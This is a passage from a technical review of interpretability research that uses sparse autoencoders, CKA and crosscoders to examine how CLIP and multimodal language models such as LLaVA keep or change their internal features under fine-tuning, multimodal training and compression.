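However, the comparison favours the adapted model because Nakka trained the SAE on it. The SAE's dictionary is likely to fit concepts that became prominent during adaptation and may lack some that the original model used. The adaptation also updated all the weights of the image encoder, so the contrast with MaPLe could come from the method, the medical images or the way of measuring.

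## How many features survive full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning trains every weight in CLIP's image encoder, so it can change how each feature is computed more than the added tokens of prompt-based adaptation can. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured how well CLIP's original features describe the model after fine-tuning. They trained a TopK SAE with 2,048 features, 16 of them active on each image, on CLIP ViT-B/16's final embeddings of the ImageNet training images. They then fine-tuned the image encoder and a linear classifier on ImageNet for ten epochs and ran the same SAE on the new embeddings.

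### One dictionary, four models

The team compared full fine-tuning with two gentler methods. *WiSE-FT* averages each weight of the fine-tuned model with the same weight in the original. An *L2 penalty* adds a term to the training loss that keeps each image's new embedding $r^{\text{ft}}$ close to its original embedding $r^0$:

$$\lambda\,\lVert r^{\text{ft}} - r^0\rVert_2^2.$$

CKA, which the next part explains, measures how similar the fine-tuned model's embeddings are to the original model's. Feature overlap measures how many features are active for the same image in both models.

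| Model | CKA with original | FVU | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| L2 penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Morelli and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning erases about 80% of the semantic concepts. Their figures show that the old dictionary no longer describes the model's embeddings, but this could also happen if the concepts have moved or if something new has been added on top of them.

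A base model's SAE dictionary can still work after all the model's weights are fine-tuned. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, tested SAEs from the base model on a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the base-model SAEs' reconstructions did almost as little damage to its predictions as using SAEs trained on the fine-tuned version. The researchers speculate that fine-tuning mostly re-weighted old features and added some new ones for chat. Something about CLIP, the ImageNet task or the training recipe must explain the different result in CLIP.

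### Comparing spaces with CKA

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two models without matching their features or their coordinates. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. One runs the same $n$ images through both models and stores the embeddings as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, after subtracting each model's average embedding. The matrix $XX^\top$ then holds the inner product of every pair of images in the first model, and $YY^\top$ holds the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables of numbers:

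$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

CKA is high if the two models represent the same images as similar. Rotating one model's space doesn't change CKA because it preserves every inner product, and scaling all the vectors by the same factor doesn't change it either. In the earlier example, where rotating the whole space by 90 degrees broke a fixed dictionary but left the model's answers the same, CKA would be 1. It fell to 0.40 in the fine-tuned CLIP, so rotation can't fully explain the dictionary's failure.

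This doesn't show that most concepts are gone, because CKA gives much more weight to the directions along which images vary most. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that a direction's contribution to CKA grows with the square of its variance.

Suppose the original model has 20 concepts on perpendicular directions, which vary independently with a variance of 1 each. Fine-tuning leaves all 20 exactly as they were and adds one new direction with a variance of 10. Then

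$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{20 \times 1^2}{20 \times 1^2 + 10^2}} = 0.41,$$

almost the same as the measured value, although the model has lost nothing. Now suppose the original model has all 21 directions and fine-tuning deletes the 20 weaker ones. CKA is $\sqrt{100/120}$ = 0.91, although 20 of the 21 concepts have disappeared.

Real networks behave similarly. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) took the last layer of the language model BERT and deleted its principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by variance), starting with the smallest. CKA did not change detectably until 97% of them were gone. By then, a classifier trained on the remaining components had fallen from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), vision embeddings reduced to their 300 strongest components still had a CKA of 0.972 with the full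 embeddings.

We can therefore infer from the CKA of 0.40 that the strongest directions changed a great deal, but we can infer little about how many weaker ones survived. For the same reason, some weakly represented concepts may have been lost under the L2 penalty even though the CKA is 1.00.

### What the overlap and the FVU count

The 80% loss figure comes from a feature overlap of 0.19. The main text of Morelli and colleagues' paper describes overlap as the share of the original features that remain active, which would mean that about 3 of each image's 16 features survive. The appendix instead divides the number of shared features by the "number of overall active features". If this means all the features active in either model, about 5 of the 16 survive (5 shared out of 27 distinct features is 0.19), and the loss is closer to 70% than 80%.

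Overlap is measured on individual images, so a hen feature that drops out of the top 16 for one photograph may still fire on others, and the dictionary hasn't necessarily lost it. Like any threshold, the top-16 cut-off also exaggerates small changes. With the L2 penalty, overlap falls to 0.67 even though CKA stays at 1.00 and the old dictionary fits almost as well as before, with an FVU of 0.23.

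Other features could make the overlap too high. As published, the SAE has no offset, so some of its features have to reconstruct the average embedding, and these probably fire on nearly every image. Three such features would produce an overlap of 3/16 = 0.19 even if none of the more specific features survived. Comparing the features of two different images in the original model would show how much overlap to expect from these common features, but Morelli and colleagues don't report this baseline.

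The FVU of 1.28 is ambiguous for a similar reason. A value above 1 means that the SAE does worse than always predicting the average embedding, but Morelli and colleagues take it to mean worse than always predicting a vector of zeros. The average is a much better guess than zeros because CLIP's image vectors are all fairly similar. If they have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of 0.48, the value given earlier for CLIP ViT-B/32, then predicting zeros has an FVU of 1/(1 − 0.48), or about 1.9.

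Fine-tuning could raise the FVU this far by adding the same vector $c$ to every embedding. If this leaves the SAE's codes unchanged, the SAE doesn't reconstruct $c$, so the squared error grows by $\lVert c\rVert^2$ while the variance stays the same. A shift with a squared length of 1.06 times the variance would then raise the FVU from 0.22 to 1.28. For CLIP, that shift is not much longer than the average embedding. It would hardly affect CKA, which subtracts the averages first. A shift could therefore explain much of the rise in FVU, but not the fall in CKA.

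### Old classifiers and new ones

Performance on other tasks suggests that many concepts survive fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues list results from earlier work for a CLIP ViT-B/16 that was fine-tuned on ImageNet, then tested on four other datasets with the original text vectors as the classifier. Average accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 86.7% for the original CLIP. The largest drop was on CIFAR-100, from 68.2% to 63.6%. A large rotation of the image space should have made the unchanged text vectors fail, so new or stronger directions, or a shift, are more likely. However, the four datasets mostly contain everyday objects and animals, many of which are also in ImageNet.

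Fine-tuning on a narrower task damages the match with the text vectors much more. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT satellite images and then tested it zero-shot on CIFAR-100. Averaged over four learning rates, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 11.3% with full fine-tuning and to 45.1% with LoRA. In one comparison, the average CKA with the original model across layers was 0.69 for full fine-tuning and 0.82 for LoRA.

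Zero-shot accuracy can fall this far without the image encoder losing the concepts. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* that training only the image encoder can misalign it with the text encoder. So for each dataset, they trained one linear classifier on the embeddings from before fine-tuning and another on those from after, and compared their accuracy. Full fine-tuning of ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT lowered this accuracy by an average of 5.7 points on eight other datasets. Most of the 49-point drop in zero-shot accuracy is probably due to misalignment with the text encoder, though the two studies used different test sets, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

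Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with nearly the same recipe as Morelli and colleagues, including the same learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs. They then tested it on textures, traffic signs, house numbers and two sets of aerial or satellite images, which have little in common with ImageNet's classes. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points on average. We would expect a bigger drop if fine-tuning had erased four-fifths of CLIP's concepts.

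The loss depends on the fine-tuning task. For ViT-B/32, it ranged from 1.0 points after training on CIFAR-100 to 11.1 after training on house numbers. The loss was also smaller for larger models. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it averaged 3.0 points for ViT-B/32 and 2.3 for ViT-L/14.

However, a new linear classifier can do well even if fine-tuning removed many of the original features, because it needs only enough information to separate the classes in one dataset and can use features that fine-tuning created. For example, a model could lose its features for rust, lace and candlelight and still tell traffic signs apart.

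### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test would be to undo the movement of the space as far as possible and then apply the old SAE again:

1. Compute the original and fine-tuned embeddings of the same images, including many that are unlike ImageNet.
2. On half of the images, fit a map from the fine-tuned embeddings back to the original ones.
3. Apply the map to the other half, encode the results with the old SAE, and measure the FVU and the overlap.

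We already know from CKA that a map that can only rotate, shift and rescale the space won't restore everything, but fitting one would show how much of the rise in FVU comes from such changes. A second map could be any linear function. If it brought the FVU back to about 0.22, most of what the SAE used to describe would still be present, and the claim that fine-tuning erased 80% of the concepts would be wrong. If the error stayed high, the information would be gone or no longer available to a linear map. *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (2025) fits maps of this kind to carry statistics about old classes into the new space after each round of fine-tuning, so that researchers can retrain the classifier without the old images.

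The FVU also depends mostly on strong directions, so counting survivors would require testing the features one by one. For each of the 2,048 features, one could train a linear classifier to predict from the fine-tuned embedding whether that feature fired in the original model. A feature would count as surviving if the prediction was about as good as from the original embedding. Repeating the test with an unrelated encoder such as DINOv2 would provide a control. If a classifier predicted the hen feature equally well from DINOv2's embedding, success with the fine-tuned CLIP would show only that CLIP can still recognise hens, not that its original hen feature had survived.

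A crosscoder could be used to find surviving features without a separate alignment step, but crosscoders tend to make shared features look specific to one model, which would overstate how many features were lost. According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), this happens even in crosscoders that reserve some features for each model.

### Fading, overlap and misreading

The crosscoder study of forgetting by Masip and colleagues offers a more detailed account of how a feature can be lost. They describe each feature by a vector $\phi_i$, whose direction and length show how the network represents it. Training can rotate this vector or change its length. Both affect the feature's *allocated capacity*, which measures how cleanly later layers can read it:

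$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}.$$

A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Suppose that "hen" and "duck" have vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, so their inner product is ½. Each has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8. If "hen" rotates until the angle is 30 degrees, the squared inner product rises to ¾ and both capacities drop to 0.57. If "hen" instead stays at 60 degrees but shrinks to half its length, its own capacity drops to 0.5, while that of "duck" rises to 0.94. In both cases, it becomes harder for later layers to recover how much "hen" is present. Retraining the classifier can't restore this lost capacity, though it can fix misalignment.

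The vision transformer in this study is tiny, with six layers and activations of 128 numbers. It learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes two at a time, starting with dogs and trucks, with a separate classifier for each pair. The crosscoder had 192 features, six active at a time, and the researchers tracked the five most important features for each pair across four training runs. In the second-to-last layer, the features' vectors grew longer while the model learned their pair and shorter when it moved on to other pairs. Overlap between features changed little, which fits the earlier conclusion that fading was the main cause of forgetting.

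When all ten classes shared a single classifier, the vectors faded less, but overlap became more of a problem. With separate classifiers, two earlier layers gained capacity, so features can disappear near the output while the layers below still represent them. In one example, a feature for flat ground faded in the last layer, and a similar one later became important in a middle layer.

Masip and colleagues also built an artificial model with 80 known features in 20 dimensions and trained it on five tasks in turn. When tasks shared half their features and the shared features had unrelated roles, performance on old tasks fell by 26% with the old readouts and 12% with retrained ones. When tasks shared all their features and used them in the same way, performance fell by 21% with the old readouts and hardly at all with retrained ones. The features had become stronger, which made the old readouts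 inaccurate. CKA stayed high in that case even though the old readouts no longer worked well.

Their theory, which assumes a linear model, predicts which features fine-tuning is most likely to damage. A feature that never fires during the new task receives no gradient, so only weight decay can make it fade. A feature that fires often but is irrelevant to the new task does receive gradient, and in the artificial model this led to the largest loss, 36%. If the same holds for CLIP, fine-tuning on ImageNet might damage a grass feature, which fires on the backgrounds of many animal photos, more than a feature for X-ray images, which ImageNet hardly ever activates. Nobody seems to have tested this on CLIP, and results from such a small network may not apply to it.

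### Fine-tuning inside the old dictionary

Morelli and colleagues also designed a method, SAE-FT, that keeps the model close to its original features during training. Let $s^0$ and $s^{\text{ft}}$ be the SAE's codes for an image in the original and the current model, and let $\Delta r$ and $\Delta s$ be the changes in the embedding and in the codes. The first part of the method is the *residual penalty*,

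$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{resid}} = \lVert \Delta r - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta s\rVert_2^2.$$

It is zero if changes in the feature strengths account for the whole change in the embedding. The paper describes this as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary, but 2,048 directions almost certainly span all 512 dimensions, so that alone would rule nothing out. The penalty is easier to understand if we write out the two changes. Since $W_{\text{dec}}s$ is the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{r}$,

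$$\Delta r - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta s = (r^{\text{ft}} - \hat{r}^{\text{ft}}) - (r^0 - \hat{r}^0).$$

The penalty therefore keeps the SAE's reconstruction error the same as before fine-tuning, so the model can change only the part of the embedding that the SAE's active features describe.

The second penalty applies to features that were inactive on the image in the original model. With $p$ features in the dictionary, the full regularisation term is

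$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} = \lambda_{\text{resid}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{resid}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{add}}}{p}\sum_{k:\,s^0_k = 0}\lvert s^{\text{ft}}_k\rvert.$$

The penalty does not apply to changes in the strength of a feature that was already active. There is no separate penalty for removing a feature, but a TopK SAE must keep 16 features active, so a newly active feature replaces any that drops out, and the penalty applies to the new one.

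Training repeats four steps for each batch of images:

1. Compute each image's embedding with the model being trained and with a frozen copy of the original.
2. Encode both embeddings with the frozen SAE.
3. Classify the image, and add the regularisation term, multiplied by an overall strength $\lambda$, to the usual classification loss.
4. Update the image encoder and the linear classifier.

The finished model doesn't need the SAE. On ImageNet, computing the original embeddings and training the SAE took about 70 minutes, compared with about 18 hours for the fine-tuning.

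### The pirate ship and the schooner

In one of the paper's examples, the original CLIP classifies a picture of a pirate ship as a schooner. The strongest feature for the picture is number 595, for schooners, followed by number 1898, for pirate ships. After SAE-FT, the two features swap places and the model classifies the picture correctly. The schooner feature stays active, which makes sense because a pirate ship looks like a schooner.

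Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose the schooner feature has a strength of 5 and the pirate-ship feature 4. Each direction has an inner product of 0.3 with its own class vector and 0.2 with the other one. Then

$$\text{schooner: } 5(0.3) + 4(0.2) = 2.3, \qquad \text{pirate ship: } 4(0.3) + 5(0.2) = 2.2.$$

If training changes the strengths to 4 and 6, the scores become 2.4 and 2.6, so the pirate ship scores higher. Neither penalty applies because both features were already active. If training had instead switched on an unused feature for cannons at a strength of 2, the second penalty would have applied. If it had moved the embedding by 0.5 without changing the codes, the residual penalty would have been 0.25.

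SAE-FT also trains the classifier, so new class vectors may also have helped with the real picture. The team looked for re-weighting across the whole ImageNet test set by measuring the average cosine similarity between an image's active features and its correct class, weighted by feature strength. It was 0.058 for the original CLIP, 0.071 with the L2 penalty and 0.086 with SAE-FT. SAE-FT also concentrated the strengths in a few features more than the L2 penalty did.

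Under SAE-FT, CKA with the original CLIP is 0.99, FVU is 0.25 and feature overlap is 0.78. These figures are partly circular, because the training loss used the same SAE that measures them. An SAE trained separately on the original CLIP, with a different random seed, would better test whether the features survive.

### How much robustness it adds

Fine-tuning often makes CLIP better on ordinary test images and worse on unusual ones. Morelli and colleagues tested this on four variants of ImageNet, which contain artistic renditions, sketches, unusually difficult photographs and a newly collected test set. They also fine-tuned CLIP on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and tested it on cameras that were in the training data and on new ones. For iWildCam the table gives the F1 score, averaged over species:

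| Method | ImageNet | Average of four variants | iWildCam, known cameras | iWildCam, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 44.8 | 33.1 |
| L2 penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 |

SAE-FT beats the L2 penalty by 0.1 points on the ImageNet variants, which is no more than its standard deviation over three runs. Nearly all the improvement over full fine-tuning therefore comes from keeping the embeddings close to the original, which doesn't require an SAE. The two methods also tie on average when the ImageNet models are tested on four other datasets (87.8%), and when the researchers fine-tune on FMoW satellite images. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the gains over direct regularisation are marginal, and present interpretability and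 finer control as SAE-FT's main advantages.

The gap is larger on iWildCam, at 3.4 points for new cameras. The original CLIP does very badly there, so a good method has to allow large changes. SAE-FT lets existing features change freely, while the L2 penalty resists every change equally and scores slightly below full fine-tuning on new cameras. This difference could plausibly explain the gap, but more runs are needed to show whether SAE-FT's advantage is reliable. Its score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.6, and the paper gives no such figure for the L2 penalty.

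SAE-FT also depends heavily on the SAE's size and sparsity. With twice as many features in the dictionary, the average on the ImageNet variants falls from 64.6% to 62.4%. With 32 active features per image instead of 16, it falls to 60.7%, not far above full fine-tuning. These runs used penalty strengths tuned for the default SAE, so some of this loss might be recoverable. Even so, the L2 penalty has the advantage of not needing an SAE.

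Mukhoti and colleagues had already tried a similar penalty on embeddings from five points in the network instead of only the last. When they fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with this penalty, the average accuracy of new linear classifiers on other datasets rose by 0.1 points, compared with the fall of 2.9 points without it. ImageNet accuracy was 85.2% in both cases. They found that preserving only the last layer was not effective, whereas the L2 penalty of Morelli and colleagues works well on the last layer alone. The results may differ because the tests do, since new linear classifiers can detect losses that don't show up in zero-shot accuracy on everyday objects.

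These results show that CLIP can learn ImageNet at least as well by reusing its old features as by fine-tuning without restrictions. The iWildCam result is more surprising because the original model could hardly classify those animals. But the penalties still allow some new features, and the paper reports overlap only for ImageNet, so we don't know how much of the improvement on iWildCam came from old ones. Because SAE-FT trains the model to reuse features, its success is evidence that reuse is sufficient for these tasks, but not that ordinary fine-tuning works this way. Without the penalties, the same recipe produced embeddings that the old dictionary could no longer describe.

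## What changes when a language model learns to use images

LLaVA processes images with a CLIP encoder that stays frozen during training, so CLIP's features don't change. Most of the learning happens in the language model, which had previously processed only text. It could develop new features for visual content, or use features it already had for words such as "above" and "red".

### From patches to words

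CLIP's encoder produces a vector for each patch of an image. A small network called a *projector* converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The original LLaVA's projector is a single matrix, and LLaVA-1.5's has two layers. The converted vectors, called image tokens, go before the user's question, and the language model processes the whole sequence as it would text. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the question's tokens can take in information from the image, but not the other way round.

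Training has two stages. The first trains only the projector, so that the frozen language model can produce captions for images. The second trains both the projector and the language model on instructions about images and example answers, many of which GPT-4 wrote, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026).

*Large Multimodal Models* (2023) reports that training the projector alone was enough for chat demonstrations, although it took longer. A language model trained only on text can therefore use image information given to it in a suitable form. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion, because steering vectors built from text in the original language model influenced how the multimodal model responded to images.

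These findings may not apply to all newer models. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes some in which a single network learns from text and images during pretraining, and the projector shrinks or disappears. Such a model has no earlier text-only version to compare it with.

### Continuing Llama's dictionary

Naghashyar and colleagues studied LLaVA-MORE, which joins CLIP ViT-L/14 to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They started from Llama Scope, an existing set of TopK SAEs for the text-only Llama, and continued training them on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 pairs of images and questions. After this training, the average FVU across layers was:

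| Tokens used in training | Starting dictionary | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama's | 0.005 |
| Text and image | Llama's | 0.032 |
| Image | Llama's | 0.037 |
| Text and image | Random | 0.050 |

These figures don't measure how well the old dictionary fits, because the SAEs had already adapted to the new activations. In the training curves, which are more informative, the error on text tokens started slightly higher in the first few layers but fell almost at once, which suggests that Llama's dictionary needed little adjustment there.

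Text tokens may also be unusually easy to reconstruct in this dataset because many of them probably belonged to a fixed prompt. Training used about 65 text tokens per image, far more than a typical question contains.

### Which features count as adapted

To find features that multimodal training had changed, Naghashyar and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction before and after the continued training on text tokens. They called a feature *adapted* if it met two conditions:

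- The cosine similarity between its old and new directions was in the lowest 25% of the dictionary.
- Its average squared strength on questions about images, which they call visual energy, was above a small threshold.

About 5% of more than a million features passed. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, repeated the procedure on two other chatbots. About 20% of features passed in PaliGemma 2 and about 13% in InternVL3.5.

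These percentages don't measure how much the models changed, because the cut-off is relative. A quarter of the features will always be in the lowest 25%, even if training hardly rotated any of them, so the share that passes can never exceed 25%. Batra and colleagues treat the 5% as consistent with earlier evidence that most features survive fine-tuning, but a percentage calculated this way can't support that conclusion.

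High similarity to Llama's dictionary is also ambiguous. A feature that never fires during the continued training gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it keeps its old direction whether or not the multimodal model still uses it. Nearly half of the features had zero visual energy, so some of the close alignment may come from features that never fired during that training.

The cause of a turn is also unclear. The stage-wise diffing described earlier uses two training paths to separate changes in the model from changes in the data, but this procedure has only one. Some features may have turned because the SAE's training data changed from general text to short questions about photographs. Training another copy of the SAE on the text-only Llama with the same questions would show how many.

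The name "visual energy" is slightly misleading, because the researchers computed it on text tokens. A feature for the word "left" could score highly regardless of the image, so they needed further tests to find features that depend on it.

### Finding and removing spatial features

To find features for spatial relations, the team compared how often each feature fired on ordinary questions and on questions with words such as "left" or "behind". In the version Batra and colleagues describe, a feature's firing rate had to be at least five percentage points higher on tokens in spatial questions, and its odds of firing at least three times as high. The researchers then replaced the questions with neutral prompts such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image." and dropped features that stopped firing. This left 711 adapted features in LLaVA-MORE.

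The neutral prompts are still about position, so a feature for the general idea of arrangement could pass this test too. Batra and colleagues also ran a better check, in which they kept the text fixed and changed the image. The average activation of the spatial features fell, which supports the claim that they respond to what is in the image.

To test whether the model uses a feature, the researchers removed its direction from the text tokens:

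$$y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot v)\,v,$$

where $y$ is the activation and $v$ is the feature's decoder direction, with length 1. They left the image tokens alone. The model then judged whether statements about spatial relations matched pictures. Removing a feature for "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on the 341 examples chosen for it, and by 0.1 points on general questions. Across the 11 features in the full results, the losses were 5.9 to 15.5 points on spatial statements and at most 0.8 points on general questions.

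This is good evidence that the directions matter for spatial judgements. The contrast with general questions is less impressive, because the team chose each feature's spatial examples from those that activated it most. Removing a feature that rarely fires on general questions can't do much harm to the answers.

One of the controls is also unclear. Naghashyar and colleagues attribute a column of near-zero effects to removing random features from the same layer. Batra and colleagues attribute the same numbers to removing the spatial feature and testing relations such as "wears" and "holds". At most one description can be correct. A separate test on PaliGemma 2 is more reassuring because removing random features lowered spatial accuracy by only 0.5 points.

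The same test on PaliGemma 2 supports the team's selection rule. Removing features chosen only because they fired more on spatial questions lowered spatial accuracy by 15.1 points and general accuracy by 25.9. With the full rule, which also requires a feature to have turned, the losses were 12.3 and 0.1 points. The added requirement therefore helped exclude features that the model needs for general tasks.

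Batra and colleagues also removed the same directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which could already read images but hadn't been through instruction tuning. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the ten features:

| Relation | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.1 | −30.6 |
| Close to | −7.5 | −18.3 |
| Ahead of | −10.3 | −10.3 |
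| Behind | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| Facing | +3.3 | −6.9 |
| Average of all ten | −3.2 | −12.3 |

The researchers conclude that the model mostly acquired these features in multimodal training rather than inheriting them from the text-only model. But the earlier version had already received some multimodal training, so the comparison can't show what the text-only model contained. They also picked the features for their large effects in the later version, using an SAE trained on that version, which biases the comparison toward larger effects there. "Ahead of" is an exception, since the model relied on that direction just as much before instruction tuning.

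### Concept shift vectors

In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) started with an already trained LLaVA and used LoRA to fine-tune three versions of its language model on image descriptions that emphasise colours, places or sentiments.

They built their dictionary with K-means, a standard clustering method, rather than an SAE. They took the language model's activations for images whose captions mention a target word, such as "bus", and sorted them into 20 groups. Each *concept* is the average activation of one group. K-means puts each picture in a single group, whereas an SAE can describe a picture of a red bus on a wet street with several separate features.

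The researchers named each concept by finding the words that the language model's output layer associates with it most strongly. They matched each old concept to the most similar new one and counted how many of these words the two shared. Some concepts were *refined*, keeping many of their words, while others changed almost completely. After training on places, concepts for "bus" included words such as "district" and "crossing".

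The team then tried to recover the new concepts from the old ones. If $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the activations for image $m$ before and after fine-tuning, and $A_k$ is the set of images in group $k$, the group's *shift vector* is the average change:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k}(b_m - a_m).$$

Adding this vector to the old concept brought it closer to its fine-tuned match for most target words. Khayatan and colleagues report in the supplement that recovery was better when the images in a group had moved in similar directions, with correlations of 0.58 for places, 0.65 for colours and 0.45 for sentiments.

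This is weaker evidence of reuse than it seems. In K-means, the old concept is the average of $a_m$ over its group, so adding the shift gives

$$\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k}a_m + \Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k}b_m.$$

The "recovered" concept is the average of the fine-tuned model's activations on the same images. Good recovery therefore shows that images which belonged together before fine-tuning still belong together afterwards, but not that the old model contained the new concept.

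For example, suppose two dog photographs have activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), so their concept is the average, (2, 0). Fine-tuning on colours moves the activations to (1, 2) and (3, 2), a shift of (0, 2). Adding this shift to the old concept gives (2, 2), which matches the new average exactly, even though the second coordinate was zero before and could represent a completely new concept.

Khayatan and colleagues mostly steered with a different kind of vector, the difference between two groups of activations within one model. Adding the vector pointing from "yes" answers to "no" answers produced 828 more answers of "no". Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 69.0% on yes/no questions and by about two points on other questions. They also steered captions away from gendered words. A single vector made 232 of 794 captions neutral, while separate vectors for individual concepts changed 632. Steering with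 these vectors affects LLaVA's output, but it doesn't depend on comparing the model before and after fine-tuning.

### Pruning and quantisation

Compression changes a model without training it on anything new. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two compression methods on LLaVA and BLIP, another model that answers questions about images. *Pruning* removed the half of the weights that contributed least to each layer's output. *Quantisation* kept all the weights but stored each one in only four bits. In both cases the researchers compressed only the image encoder and the part that connects it to the language model.

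They trained crosscoders on the original and compressed models, using the CLS token from the image encoder's last layer. For LLaVA, this is a study of CLIP itself. The accuracy column gives the range of losses on three question-answering tests:

| Model | Compression | Shared features | Average similarity of shared directions | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Pruning | 98% | 0.10 | 5.4–6.7 |
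| BLIP | Quantisation | 64% | 0.69 | 1.8–2.3 |
| LLaVA | Pruning | 92% | 0.47 | 5.9–7.7 |
| LLaVA | Quantisation | 76% | 0.73 | 2.3–3.4 |

Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps most features but rotates or weakens them, while quantisation keeps fewer features but changes their directions less.

However, the shares of surviving features aren't comparable, because the team set different limits on the relative norm, which is 0.5 when a feature's decoder vectors are equally long in both models. A shared feature had to score between 0.45 and 0.55 in the pruned LLaVA, and between 0.55 and 0.96 in the quantised one. The quantised range therefore excludes a feature whose vectors are equally long but includes one whose vector is 24 times as long in the quantised model.

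The large rotations are also hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy. In the pruned BLIP, an average similarity of 0.10 means the shared directions are nearly perpendicular to the original ones. The rest of the model was not trained to use the new directions, yet accuracy fell by only five to seven points. Either the crosscoder exaggerates the rotation, or the answers depend little on the CLS token. The second explanation is plausible for LLaVA, because its language model uses the patch tokens.

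The crosscoders may well be unreliable with so little data. The team trained dictionaries of 3,072 or more features on 70% of 672 examples, and between 24% and 75% of the features in the smaller dictionaries were dead. Comparing two identical copies of the original model would show how much rotation the method finds when nothing has changed.

### Setting the results beside CLIP's

The three methods classify features by different rules:

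| Study | Reused | Changed | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naghashyar and colleagues; Batra and colleagues | Direction stays similar | Direction is among the 25% least similar, and the feature is active | No separate test |
| Khayatan and colleagues | Closest match shares many words | Closest match shares few words | Same as changed |
| Elluru and colleagues | Vectors of comparable length, cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | Vectors of comparable length, cosine similarity below 0.5 | Vector much longer in the compressed model |

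Batra and colleagues distinguish a *rotated* feature, which has a new direction but a similar role, from a *repurposed* one, which also fires on different inputs, but their selection rule doesn't separate the two. This matters for the comparison with CLIP because remapping can happen without any change in direction.

The two measures of change also differ, so we can't infer that the language model changed less than CLIP did. The feature overlap of 0.19 for fully fine-tuned CLIP came from running a fixed SAE on the same images before and after training. The 5% of adapted features in LLaVA-MORE came from letting the SAE change and ranking how far its directions moved.

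A closer comparison would run Llama Scope's SAEs, without further training, on both Llama and LLaVA-MORE. It would give both models the same projected image tokens and questions, then measure the FVU and the feature overlap. Llama was never trained on image tokens, so any visual features that fired in both models would be strong candidates for reuse.
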